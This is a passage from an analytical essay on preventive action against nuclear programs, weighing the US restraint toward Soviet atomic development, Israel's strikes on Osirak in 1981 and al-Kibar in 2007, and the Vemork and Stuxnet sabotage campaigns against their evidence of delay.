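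But Stalin gave up much less in these retreats than he would have by abandoning the bomb. He had made the Soviet program an urgent priority within two weeks of Hiroshima, while the country was in ruins. The Berlin crisis also suggests that atomic threats worked slowly, if at all. In July 1948 the United States sent B-29s to Britain as a show of force, although they could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months and ended only after the Western airlift had proved able to supply the city. Avey found little direct evidence that Soviet leaders considered an American atomic response when making decisions about Berlin.

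An ultimatum would also have needed a believable plan for what to do if Stalin refused. In 1946 that would have meant starting a war with nine bombs, and in 1948 with about 50. Few American officials knew these numbers, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had given Soviet intelligence figures for the production of bomb material. Soviet scientists could estimate the stockpile from those figures, so Washington would have found it hard to bluff.

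Stalin could also have agreed and then cheated. Inspectors would have needed access to factories, mines and closed towns across the largest country in the world. Nitze's group thought that effective atomic control would require opening up the Soviet Union so much that the Soviet system would change, or at least begin to. Stalin might have seen a demand for inspection as much like a demand to give up power. If he had stalled instead, each month of argument would have brought his scientists closer to a test.

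An ultimatum could hardly have made Stalin try much harder to build a bomb, because the Soviet program already had first call on the country's resources. The common objection that threats can make a state speed up its program therefore has little force here. Stalin might have signed an agreement under threat, but a halt would have required him to keep admitting inspectors for years, with the United States ready to go to war whenever he stopped.

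### Why the United States held back

The shortage of bombs, which lasted until at least 1948, only partly explains why the United States did not start a preventive war. The stockpile was so secret that most people who argued about preventive war did not know its size. The policy also stayed the same after the shortage ended. By 1954 the United States had about 1,700 bombs and the Soviet Union had an estimated 150. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with atomic weapons, which may also have discouraged an attack.

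The documents contain much stronger evidence of fear of the Soviet army. In 1948 American combat forces in Germany totaled about two divisions, and in March 1949 the Western allies could muster only about ten. The Soviet Union had 30 to 35 divisions in eastern Europe and at least another 135 at home. The National Security Council estimated in November 1948 that Soviet forces could overrun all of continental Europe, and the Near East as far as Cairo, in about six months. Avey thinks some American estimates exaggerated Soviet strength, but that Western forces were still inadequate.

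This was also the main military argument of Nitze's group against starting a war. They expected that an atomic attack would do great damage without making the Kremlin surrender, that the Soviet Union could still dominate most or all of Eurasia, and that Western Europe would suffer terribly in the long war that followed. Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, generalize this explanation, arguing that a state with strong conventional forces rarely faces a believable threat of preventive attack because the attacker would lose too much in the war. The Soviet case fits this well. The American economy was more than twice the size of the Soviet one, but that advantage would have mattered mainly in a long war.

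The United States knew too little about the location of Soviet nuclear sites to attack them without starting a general war, although its bombers could have found Moscow. Truman could not send a few aircraft against a single reactor whose position he knew, as Israel did in 1981. Better intelligence might have given him that choice, but the Soviet army could still have responded to a raid on the Urals by invading Western Europe.

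Moral objections are harder to weigh. Nitze's group wrote that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that being responsible for one would be "morally corrosive". The group also expected many people, especially in western Europe, to doubt that the war was just, which would make it harder to build a stable order afterwards. It considered these objections strong enough to rule out preventive war, but accepted a preemptive attack if a Soviet blow was already on its way or about to fall.

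The same government was planning to kill millions of Soviet civilians if war came, so the objection was to starting the war rather than to the killing. Some people even thought it immoral not to act while the country still could, according to Buhite and Hamel's *War for Peace* (1990), which traces the American debate from 1945 to 1955. Most Americans, though, wanted to be done with fighting. The armed forces shrank from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later, and a president who wanted a preventive war would have had to reverse that. The public reaction to Matthews and Anderson gives some idea of the political opposition such a president would have faced, though by 1950 the risk of Soviet atomic retaliation had added to it.

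The belief that there was still time helps explain why the debate had so little urgency before August 1949. It can explain the restraint that followed only if officials kept finding reasons to think the real danger was a few years away, and to some extent they did. Nitze's group expected the Soviet Union to be able to launch a devastating surprise attack within four or five years, and proposed rearming in the meantime. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988–89) shows how seriously American officials in this period took the prospect of losing their nuclear advantage.

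The question came up again in 1954, as the new deadline approached, when a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet Union had a large stock of hydrogen bombs. David Rosenberg recounts the episode in *The Origins of Overkill* (1983). The army chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this went against the country's founding principles. Later that year President Eisenhower approved a policy paper that rejected both preventive war and acts intended to provoke one.

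## Bombing a single reactor: Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007

Israel twice had a single known target whose owner was too weak to hit back, an advantage Truman never had. It destroyed a French-built reactor near Baghdad in 1981 and a reactor of North Korean design in eastern Syria in 2007, before either had started up. Iraq then spent a decade on a secret program to enrich uranium. As far as outsiders have found, Syria did not try again.

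### The reactor France sold

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. Reiter writes that it would have produced enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused, but in 1975 it agreed to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor and a much smaller one for training. The larger reactor, Osirak, was to sit in a pool of ordinary water at the Tuwaitha research centre, about 12 miles southeast of Baghdad. Italy supplied laboratories, including "hot cells" (shielded rooms where technicians could extract plutonium from spent fuel).

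The fuel itself was a danger because it was uranium enriched to 93%, which a bomb-maker could use without enriching it further. France delivered about 12 kilograms in 1980, containing about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, less than half the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold. France had tried to substitute a new fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7%, but Iraq insisted on the original terms.

French technicians were to work at the site until 1989 and file daily reports, in addition to the IAEA's inspections. French officials also took secret precautions and described them to Washington, according to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), a reprint of a study by the US National Security Archive. One was to irradiate the fuel in advance, which makes it dangerous to handle and so harder to steal. It is unclear whether Israel knew of these measures.

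Israel did know that in September 1975 Saddam Hussein, then vice president, had publicly called the reactor purchase the first actual step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israeli diplomats lobbied France, Italy and the United States for years but failed to get the sale cancelled. In April 1979 saboteurs, probably Israeli, blew up the reactor's core while it was awaiting shipment in a warehouse on the French coast. Air Force Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012) puts the resulting setback at six months. Someone also murdered an Egyptian engineer in Paris who was working for the Iraqi program, but the program continued.

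### The Iranian and Israeli raids

Iran was the first to bomb the site, on 30 September 1980, eight days into its war with Iraq. Four Iranian F-4 Phantoms crossed the border and climbed until Iraqi radar could detect them. Two then dropped low and headed for Tuwaitha. Unredacted's *When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012) reproduces the CIA's report of the next day, which found that the bombs had hit "only secondary buildings". A later account, which gives no sources, says two bombs bounced off the reactor's dome, and an Iranian pilot complained that the bombs were useless.

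Even so, the raid interrupted the work. About 400 French staff left Iraq, according to Unredacted, and Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months, saying the plant was unsafe. Reiter adds that some French technicians stayed and had access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it.

Israel's security cabinet debated attacking the reactor two weeks after Iran did. The deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb and expected a raid to do serious political damage. Prime Minister Menachem Begin overruled them. He wanted to strike before the reactor started up, because bombing a running reactor could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israeli intelligence expected startup between July and November 1981. Begin was also behind in the polls and doubted that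 the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, would attack if he won the coming election. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) concludes that domestic politics was the main reason for the timing.

Israeli planners rejected a commando raid, which would have needed more than 200 people and heavy transport aircraft deep inside Iraq. They chose to bomb the reactor with the F-16, a new American fighter that could reach Baghdad and return without refuelling. Israel had not expected F-16s until 1982, but it got some early because the United States had built them for Iran and cancelled the sale after the Iranian revolution.

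On 7 June 1981, eight F-16s took off from Etzion, an air base in Sinai, escorted by six F-15s. Each F-16 carried two unguided 2,000-pound bombs. The planners rejected guided bombs because clouds could spoil the aim and the pilots would have had to fly steadily over the target. They calculated that eight direct hits would destroy the reactor, and that dropping 16 bombs gave a 99% chance of success. Reaching 99% would require each bomb to have about a three in four chance of hitting, assuming the hits were independent.

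The aircraft flew more than 600 miles, mostly over Saudi desert at 100 to 150 feet, without using radio or radar. King Hussein of Jordan saw them pass over his yacht in the Gulf of Aqaba and sent Iraq a warning, but it never reached anyone in authority. Four miles from the reactor the F-16s climbed to 5,000 feet, dived and released their bombs. The attack took 80 seconds, and 14 of the 16 bombs hit. The Iraqi anti-aircraft crews were at supper with their radars switched off. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French technician died, and all the Israeli aircraft returned.

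Israel had about 650 military aircraft and needed only 14 to bomb the Iraqi reactor in 1981. The reactor stood above ground at a well-known location, and its French builders had published its general design. The director of the CIA had given Israel access to American satellite photographs of Tuwaitha. Israeli pilots had practised for nine months, partly by diving at a radar dome in the Negev desert. Ford, an American fighter pilot, thinks no other country in the region could have planned and flown the mission. Iran was closer and already at war with Iraq, but its own attempt to bomb the reactor had failed.

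Israel also faced only minor consequences for the raid. Iraq was fighting Iran, had no border with Israel and did not retaliate. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack but imposed no penalty. The IAEA suspended technical aid to Israel, and the United States held back new F-16s until September. The American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had proposed condemning Israel harshly but not punishing it, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* (2021).

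### Iraq's secret program

The CIA reported in *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) that the bombs had wrecked the reactor's containment vessel and control room but had done little harm to its many underground parts. It thought France could rebuild the reactor in one to three years. Saudi Arabia offered to help pay, but the war with Iran kept European engineers away, Iraq was short of money, and France insisted on supplying only Caramel fuel. By 1984 France had shelved the project, and the reactor was never rebuilt.

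Three months after the raid, Saddam released Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, from detention and put him back to work. Jafar later wrote that Saddam told him Iraq needed something to deter Israel and should build it in secret. Jafar talked Saddam out of leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, reportedly saying, "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them." Because Iraq stayed in the treaty, IAEA inspectors could keep confirming that the reactor was in ruins.

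Reiter writes that the program grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. These figures come from Jafar's memoirs and from Khidhir Hamza, a scientist whose honesty several colleagues disputed, so they are better evidence of a very large expansion than of its exact size. Hamza elsewhere put the number at 12,000 scientists and technicians within six years.

The scientists chose uranium and worked on several ways of enriching it at once. One was electromagnetic separation, which the Manhattan Project had used. A magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the heavier ones swing wider, so the two isotopes land in separate collectors. The method uses a lot of power and yields little, but a country can build the equipment without the most tightly controlled imports. Iraq also tried pushing uranium gas through barriers, and later concentrated on centrifuges.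 It obtained centrifuge technology from West Germany, a separation plant from a Yugoslav builder, and uranium ore from Brazil, Portugal and Niger. In 1985 it started designing a secret reactor that would have reused pumps and heat exchangers from the ruins of Osirak, but it dropped the project three years later.

American intelligence largely missed Iraq's change of direction. In August 1981 State Department analysts warned that the raid was a temporary setback and might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, as the Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021) reports. But two years later the CIA saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program". It thought Iraq could not make bomb material before the 1990s, and then only if a foreign supplier sold it another large reactor. Its analysts were focused on reactors, the route Israel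 had bombed. They noticed that Iraqi officials had become more secretive, and thought Iraq's interest in enriching uranium with lasers was unlikely to produce results soon.

The program advanced slowly despite its funding. *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025) describes fitful progress until 1987, with both organisational and scientific problems. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, it had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant with 1,000. Jafar expected that plant to be ready in 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough uranium for one bomb and could have enriched another 10 kilograms a year. David Albright, a former inspector, estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and for three more each year from 1997.

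After the invasion Saddam ordered a shortcut to a bomb, using the reactor fuel that had survived the raid. Iraq still had the 12 kilograms of French uranium and about 14 kilograms enriched to 80% for its older Soviet reactor. Engineers planned to build some 50 centrifuges to enrich the Soviet fuel to 93%. Together the two stocks held about 22 kilograms of uranium-235, a little under the IAEA's threshold but possibly enough for a skilled designer. Some UN inspectors later speculated that Iraq could have built a device by mid-1991. Reiter thinks it was further off, because the centrifuges did not exist and the scientists had not finished designing the bomb.

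The raid destroyed the reactor but left this fuel in Iraq. In 1983 the CIA nevertheless counted stealing the fuel among the options that Iraq had lost until France rebuilt the reactor. Inspectors kept checking the fuel, and this probably did more to protect it than the raid did, until the Iraqi government, facing war, decided to take it anyway.

### What the two sides need to be true

Reiter's view that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium is the weakest part of the case against the raid, because even a low output would have added up over the roughly nine years between the reactor's expected start and the invasion of Kuwait. By the CIA's estimate, the lowest of the four main ones, Iraq could have made enough plutonium for a bomb by about the end of 1989 if the reactor ran constantly at full power. However, a US Congressional Research Service study estimated that one warhead would take 10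 to 30 years under the most likely conditions. The reactor's pipes also had flaws that would have cost some $25 million to repair, according to Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran the centrifuge program. These technical limits make an Iraqi plutonium bomb by 1990 doubtful, but they do not rule it out.

The stronger argument is that Iraq could not have made the plutonium without being noticed. By Reiter's account, producing enough for one weapon would have meant moving uranium rods in and out of the pool about 1,200 times. Each rod was a metre long, weighed up to 20 kilograms and was highly radioactive. Iraq could have made plutonium faster, perhaps 10 kilograms a year, by surrounding the core with a blanket of natural uranium, but the CIA strongly believed that the IAEA or the French would detect the blanket. The work would also have consumed about six loads of fuel instead of the usual three or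 four, all of which had to come from France.

Defenders of the raid trust the inspectors much less. Iraq had shut them out in 1980, and a wartime blackout in January 1981 showed how Iraq might disable their cameras. Air Force Magazine calls the inspections worthless, noting that Iraq could reject inspectors it disliked and did not let inspectors see the Italian laboratory. The IAEA's later record partly supports this criticism, since its inspectors visited Tuwaitha throughout the 1980s without discovering the enrichment program. But in those years they checked only what Iraq had declared, and Osirak would have been the most closely watched declared building in the country, with resident French staff. Their failure to find hidden workshops is therefore weak evidence that they would have missed 1,200 movements of fuel in a pool.

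Detection would have stopped Iraq from producing plutonium only if France had then acted on it. France had pledged to withhold fuel if Iraq misused the reactor, and its refusal to sell the gas-graphite type suggests the pledge was serious. But France wanted Iraqi oil and arms contracts, and had given in to Iraq over Caramel fuel in 1980. Reiter's case depends heavily on France being firmer with Iraq in a crisis than it had been during the sale.

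The finding that the 1981 raid triggered a weapons program is persuasive if a program means people, money and a plan, but Saddam already wanted a bomb. In private meetings from 1978 onwards he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel, as Bennett Ramberg recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. According to Hamza, in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build one. But he also jailed two of his best scientists, and Iraq lacked the larger facilities and steady direction that a program requires. Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Jafar and others, described the effort before the raid as "directionless and disorganized".

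The finding also requires that the raid, not the war with Iran, caused the expansion. The best evidence is timing. Iraq had been at war for a year when Saddam released Jafar, and by Jafar's account Saddam talked about Israel. According to *Osirak Revisited* (Lewis 2005), the Iraqi scientists who later wrote or spoke about the program agreed that the secret enrichment effort began in the days just after the raid. Some of them had an interest in presenting their earlier work as peaceful. The American team that later searched for Iraqi weapons, led by Charles Duelfer, dated the turn to secret enrichment less precisely, to the mid-1980s, and attributed it to both the raid and the failure to replace the reactor.

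Jeremy Tamsett made the fullest case for the raid, in an article that Reiter answers at length. Tamsett argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which posed problems it could not solve in time. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that enrichment was harder and slower. But Tamsett assumed that Osirak could make 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, three times the Israeli estimate. Even with a lower figure, the raid prevented a bomb before the invasion of Kuwait only if Iraq would otherwise have made the plutonium without losing its fuel supply, separated it and built a working weapon by August 1990.

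That last step is a serious difficulty. In 1991, after ten years of lavish spending, Iraqi scientists had still not mastered the explosive lenses that squeeze the core or the device that starts the chain reaction. They would have faced these problems with either plutonium or enriched uranium, and a bomb made from Osirak's plutonium would not have worked without the lenses. Hamza said that Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990 without the raid, but a much smaller staff would have had to solve the same problems sooner.

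Ford estimates that the raid gave Israel at least five to ten years of relief. That figure fits the date at which Iraq might have had a bomb, but Ford attributes all the time that passed to the raid. Reiter's estimate of almost no delay rests on better evidence, though Reiter should concede more fully that Saddam might well have turned to secret enrichment without the raid if France had caught Iraq cheating and cut off the fuel. In that case, the raid would have brought the secret program forward by the years Iraq would otherwise have spent on a failed attempt with the reactor, and no document can show how many years that would have been.

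Lewis sees the choice as one between an inspected reactor and secret enrichment, and prefers the reactor. That difference affects how much superiority an attacker needs more than the dispute over how the strike changed Iraq's timeline does. In June 1981 Israel knew where Iraq's best hope of a bomb was and could destroy it in 80 seconds. By 1990 neither Israel nor the United States knew where most of the program was.

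### Al-Kibar

The Syrian reactor stood at al-Kibar, in a desert valley near the Euphrates in Deir ez-Zor province. Construction began around 2001, and Syria did not declare the reactor to the IAEA. American officials later described it as a gas-graphite reactor closely resembling the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea made its plutonium. France had refused to sell Iraq a reactor of this type. It would have run on natural uranium, so Syria did not need a supplier of enriched fuel, and it could have made roughly a bomb's worth of plutonium a year. The builders hid its shape inside a plain square shell and kept power lines and visible air defences away.

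The two main objections to the Osirak raid hardly apply to the 2007 strike on Syria, because the Syrian reactor suited plutonium production and neither inspectors nor foreign technicians with a duty to report were watching it. But nobody had found a plant where Syria could separate the plutonium, or any work on a weapon.

Israel discovered what the building was only a few months before the reactor was ready. In March 2007 Israeli agents reportedly copied photographs from the computer of a senior Syrian nuclear official who was visiting Vienna. The photographs showed North Koreans at the site and the inside of the building during construction. Years of satellite images of the outside had not revealed its purpose. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the building. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he proposed diplomacy instead, and that the CIA had high confidence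 that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program.

Israel attacked shortly after midnight on 6 September 2007. According to Air Force Magazine, F-15s and F-16s destroyed the building with Maverick missiles and 500-pound bombs, which were much lighter than the weapons used against Osirak. Syria's air defence system was larger than Iraq's had been in 1981, and Israel apparently jammed or deceived it. Syria also shared a border with Israel and had missiles that could reach Israeli cities, so retaliation was a greater danger than it had been with Iraq.

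Israel tried to reduce that danger by not claiming the attack, so that President Bashar al-Assad would feel less pressure to respond. Begin's government had announced the 1981 raid the next day, but Olmert's government used military censorship to keep the story out of the Israeli press, and Israel did not officially admit the attack until March 2018. Syria said only that Israel had hit a building "related to the military". No other Arab government criticised the raid, and the main foreign complaint came from North Korea.

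Within weeks Syrian workers had demolished what was left, buried it and put up a new building there. The United States published its evidence in April 2008. Syria let IAEA inspectors visit once, that June, and they found particles of chemically processed uranium. Syria then refused further access. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its board referred the matter to the Security Council, which took no action.

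The inquiry resumed after Assad fell in December 2024. The new government gave IAEA inspectors access to places the agency had long suspected were connected to the reactor. In September 2025 the agency reported a significant number of processed natural uranium particles at one of three such sites. Some matched the conversion of refined ore into uranium oxide, an early stage in making reactor fuel. Syria's new authorities said they had no information to explain the particles. The finding strengthens the evidence that the project included more than one building, but it does not show that anyone continued it after the raid. A reactor like this needs about 50 tonnes of natural uranium for its first load, and inspectors had not accounted for any such stock.

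### Why Syria did not rebuild

The civil war began in March 2011, three and a half years after the raid, so it cannot explain why Assad did not start again in 2008, though it is often given as a reason. It does explain why nothing followed later, since the government lost control of much of the east, and the Islamic State held the area around al-Kibar for several years. The first reactor had taken about six years to build, so the absence of a new one by 2011 is weak evidence by itself that Assad had not started again. The lack of any known new site, purchases or recruitment from those years is stronger evidence, although the inspectors had so little access that they could have missed a small effort.

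Israel's silence probably helps to explain why Syria did not retaliate, since a government that can pretend nothing happened may feel less need to hit back in public. It is a much weaker explanation for why Syria did not rebuild, because such a government can still build another reactor in secret. After the 1981 raid, which Israel announced publicly, Saddam did not respond militarily but pursued a secret nuclear program. Assad also took no revenge after April 2008, when American evidence made it impossible to keep pretending that nothing had happened, although by then the crisis had cooled.

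Ramberg explains this by dependence on foreign help, arguing that bombing can halt a program if the country lacks the scientific capacity to rebuild. Syria's only declared reactor was a tiny 30-kilowatt one from China, and the country had far fewer scientists than the hundreds Iraq could call on in 1981. To start again, Syria would have needed North Korea to send designs, parts and people a second time. North Korea was then negotiating over its own program, and in October 2007 it promised not to transfer nuclear materials or know-how. It had just broken similar promises, so this one is only modest evidence that the help had stopped.

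Exposure also made it harder for Syria to rebuild, so the two explanations are hard to separate. After 2007 American and Israeli intelligence services were looking for this kind of building in Syria and for North Korean shipments to it. A supplier becomes more cautious when its customer is being watched, and a customer without its own engineers cannot switch to something smaller. Iraq's experience suggests that exposure alone is not enough to stop a program, because Iraq was also under suspicion after 1981 and had inspectors in the country, but Jafar's staff could still try another route.

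Syrian records could help explain why Assad did not replace the reactor. If they show that he asked North Korea for another and was refused, the main cause would be Syria's dependence on its supplier. If he never asked, fear of another raid or a loss of interest would be a more likely explanation. Assad already had chemical weapons to deter Israel, and may have decided that a second reactor was not worth the risk.

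### Bottlenecks bought abroad

Neither Iraq nor Syria could build a reactor itself, so the reactor was a bottleneck in both countries. A single raid was therefore more effective than it would have been against a home-grown program, but the length of the delay depended on whether a third country would replace the reactor. Israel could not make France refuse to rebuild Osirak, and two years after the raid the CIA still thought France and Italy were unlikely to cut off nuclear cooperation with Iraq. France backed out for its own reasons, partly because its new president, François Mitterrand, was friendlier to Israel and stricter about nuclear exports, and partly because the war with Iran was ruining Iraq's finances.

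A supplier willing to enforce limits can also control such a bottleneck without bombing. France could have stopped Osirak by withholding fuel. The raid destroyed the reactor and ended that control, and as a result the foreign technicians who were the best witnesses to what Iraq was doing went home. The case for bombing al-Kibar was stronger because nobody had comparable control over it. Its supplier was as secretive as its buyer, and its fuel needed no enrichment.

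How long the effect lasted also depended on what else the country could buy. Iraq replaced one large purchase from one government with many smaller ones from companies in several countries, and trained its own people to assemble the equipment. Some sellers did not know what it was for. Iraq's opponents did not know the program existed, and to hold it back after 1981 they would have had to keep finding and blocking enough of those purchases.

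## Covert sabotage: Stuxnet and the campaign against Iran before 2025

An attacker that cannot bomb a plant, or does not want the war that might follow, can try to secretly sabotage its equipment. Sabotage takes much less force than an air raid but far more knowledge of the target, and the owner may never find out who was responsible. Israel and the United States relied on sabotage against Iran for about fifteen years. The best-known precedent dates from the Second World War.

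### Heavy water at Vemork

German physicists needed heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow the neutrons in a reactor fuelled with natural uranium. Their main source was a hydroelectric plant at Vemork in occupied Norway, which made it as a by-product of fertiliser production. On the night of 27 February 1943, Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the basement and blew up the 18 cells that concentrated the heavy water. About 500 kilograms of it ran down the drains, and all the commandos escaped.

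The plant was producing again within a few months. In November more than 140 American bombers attacked it, killing about 20 Norwegian civilians but leaving most of the equipment in the basement intact. The Germans then decided to move their remaining stock to Germany. In February 1944 saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it across a lake, killing 14 Norwegian civilians and four German soldiers.

By then, little was left of the German bomb program. The army had concluded in early 1942 that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and physicists carried on with small reactor experiments. Their last reactor, built in 1945 with about 1.5 tonnes of heavy water, never sustained a chain reaction. The sabotage may have kept Germany from building a working reactor, but even with one, a plutonium bomb would still have been years away. The Allies thought the program they were attacking was much more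 dangerous than it was.

### How Stuxnet broke centrifuges

Iran's main enrichment plant was in underground halls at Natanz. Its IR-1 centrifuges came from an old European design that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan had stolen and later sold. They broke often, but Iran could make new ones faster than the old ones failed. Iran also built a protection system to keep the plant running. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours, and if this raised the gas pressure, another valve let out the excess.

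*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), by a German specialist in industrial control systems, reconstructs the attack from the code and pictures of the plant. An early version of Stuxnet took over the Siemens controllers that ran the centrifuges' protection system. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them to the control room in a loop while it closed valves so that gas kept flowing into the centrifuges but could not get out. The rising pressure strained the rotors, the fast-spinning tubes inside. This version was active by late 2007 and affected only six of the 18 cascades in a block, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5* (2013).

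The attackers switched to a simpler method in 2009. The new version raised the rotors from their normal speed of about 63,000 revolutions per minute to as much as 84,600 for 15 minutes. The top speed was close to the limit an aluminium rotor can withstand. About a month later, it sent the motors commands to slow almost to a stop and then speed up again, which took 50 minutes. As a rotor speeds up or slows down, it passes through speeds at which it vibrates violently and may break.

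American officials later praised the false readings as perhaps the most brilliant part of the code. Langner found that only the early version played back recorded readings. The later version suspended the plant's control program, so any display of rotor speed would have kept showing the last value, but someone in the hall without ear protection could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down.

Langner thinks the attackers limited the damage on purpose. If the early version had let the pressure keep rising, the gas would have turned solid and wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but Iranian engineers would soon have found out why. Frequent unexplained failures could look like bad workmanship. *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*, the Irish Times' reprint of David Sanger's June 2012 New York Times report, describes how managers shut down whole groups of 164 centrifuges to look for the cause when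 a few failed. They also fired people, and reportedly posted staff inside the plant to radio back what they saw, because they no longer trusted the instruments.

### What the operation took

The attackers needed to know how the plant's controllers, valves and motors were connected. They first planted a program that mapped the control system and sent the plans back, which took months. They apparently also knew which devices set the speed of the motors, although Iran had not disclosed this to the IAEA.

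The developers then had to test the code. Libya had bought the same type of centrifuge from Khan and handed its machines to the United States after giving up its weapons program in 2003. American laboratories used some of them to build partial copies of Natanz, and dividing the work among several sites kept most of the staff from learning its purpose. Langner thinks the tests must have used real uranium gas, because an empty centrifuge behaves quite differently.

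The plant had no internet connection, so someone had to carry the code in. NL Times' *Netherlands played crucial role in sabotaging Iran's nuclear program* (2019) reported that an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence visited several times and brought the code in on a USB stick. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant instead named the Dutch engineer Erik van Sabben and said he had installed a water pump carrying the code. SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware Into Iranian Nuclear Facility* quotes Langner's objection that a water pump cannot hold a copy of Stuxnet. In both accounts, Dutch intelligence supplied someone who had access to the plant.

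De Volkskrant also reported that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop, a figure it traced to Michael Hayden, a former head of the CIA. Two well-known security researchers doubted that figure. If it is right, and Stuxnet broke about 1,000 centrifuges, the attackers spent $1 million to $2 million per centrifuge.

Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, compares the costs and benefits to both sides and concludes, according to a Belfer Center summary, that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and was relatively ineffective. Lindsay (2013), in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, likewise argues that such weapons are hard to build and only slightly increase a strong state's power over a weak one. But American officials also wanted to persuade Israel not to bomb Iran, and they brought Israel into the operation partly to convince it that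 sabotage was working. If Stuxnet helped to postpone an Israeli air raid, it may have been worth the money to Washington even if Iran lost little.

### A thousand centrifuges

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimated the damage from the centrifuge counts in IAEA inspection reports. The number of installed centrifuges peaked at 8,692 in November 2009. By late January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in one block, and the study concluded that about 1,000 centrifuges had broken. The officials Sanger cites placed a similar loss in the summer of 2010, but the inspectors' counts support the earlier date.

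IR-1 centrifuges often failed even without sabotage, at rates of up to 10% a year. At that rate, a plant with 8,692 of them would lose about 220 in three months, so a loss of 1,000 was more than four times the expected number. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but could not rule out a badly made batch of centrifuges.

Their counts also show that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from 4,920 in June 2009 to 3,772 in early 2010. But Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose. The IAEA reported running totals for Natanz, so the output between reports is the difference between one total and the next. The weights are for uranium hexafluoride.

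| Period | Output (kg) | Average per month (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| August to October 2009 | 255 | 85 |
| November 2009 to January 2010 | 302 | 101 |
| February to April 2010 | 362 | 120 |
| May to early August 2010 | 376 | 118 |
| August to October 2010 | 380 | 134 |
| November 2010 to early February 2011 | 423 | 133 |

Monthly output was about 40% higher in the spring of 2010 than in the autumn before the breakages. Iran had plenty of spare machines and probably replaced broken ones first in the cascades that were producing. But the plant made much less than its design allowed, and for part of 2010 it used more uranium gas per kilogram of product. In November 2010 Iran stopped enriching for several days without saying why.

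In the spring of 2010, about 3,900 centrifuges produced 120 kilograms a month, or roughly 31 kilograms per thousand machines. At that rate, losing a thousand for a year would have reduced Iran's output by about 370 kilograms, or three months' production. The true loss was probably smaller, because some of the broken machines had not been enriching uranium.

### Two years' delay, or none

The Obama administration estimated internally that the sabotage delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, and Langner also estimated two years. Some experts inside and outside the government were sceptical. Measuring the plant's growth instead of its output gives a delay close to the official estimate. In November 2010 Iran had about 4,800 centrifuges enriching, according to Oneindia's *Stuxnet may have destroyed 1,000 Iranian nuke fuel centrifuges a year ago* (2011). That was slightly fewer than in June 2009,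 so by this measure the plant had not grown in 17 months. Officials have not published how they made their estimate, and Stuxnet may not have caused all of that pause.

Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of damage from Stuxnet is circumstantial, that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and that Iran may have gained from it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* quotes Barzashka as saying that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, while foreign governments relaxed because they believed the program had suffered a major setback.

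The output figures support Barzashka's view that Stuxnet did little harm, but they don't prove that it did none. Barzashka accepts that enrichment might have grown faster without the attack. Sanger similarly told Michigan Public (2012) that nobody will ever know whether Iran would have built much better centrifuges if its engineers had not been hunting for faults. The claim that Iran gained from the attack is harder to support. Better computer security protects a plant without enriching more uranium, and there is little sign that other governments relaxed, since the UN, the United States and the European Union all imposed heavy new sanctions in the summer of 2010.

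In early 2011, Iran Times reported, Albright and colleagues suggested that the losses might hurt Iran more than they seemed to, because it might have enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s in total. But by late 2013 Iran had installed more than 18,000. Its cumulative production of low-enriched uranium had grown from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. This record fits an enrichment delay of a few months much better than a two-year delay, although the attack may have slowed work on better centrifuges by an unknown amount.

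### False results for bomb designers

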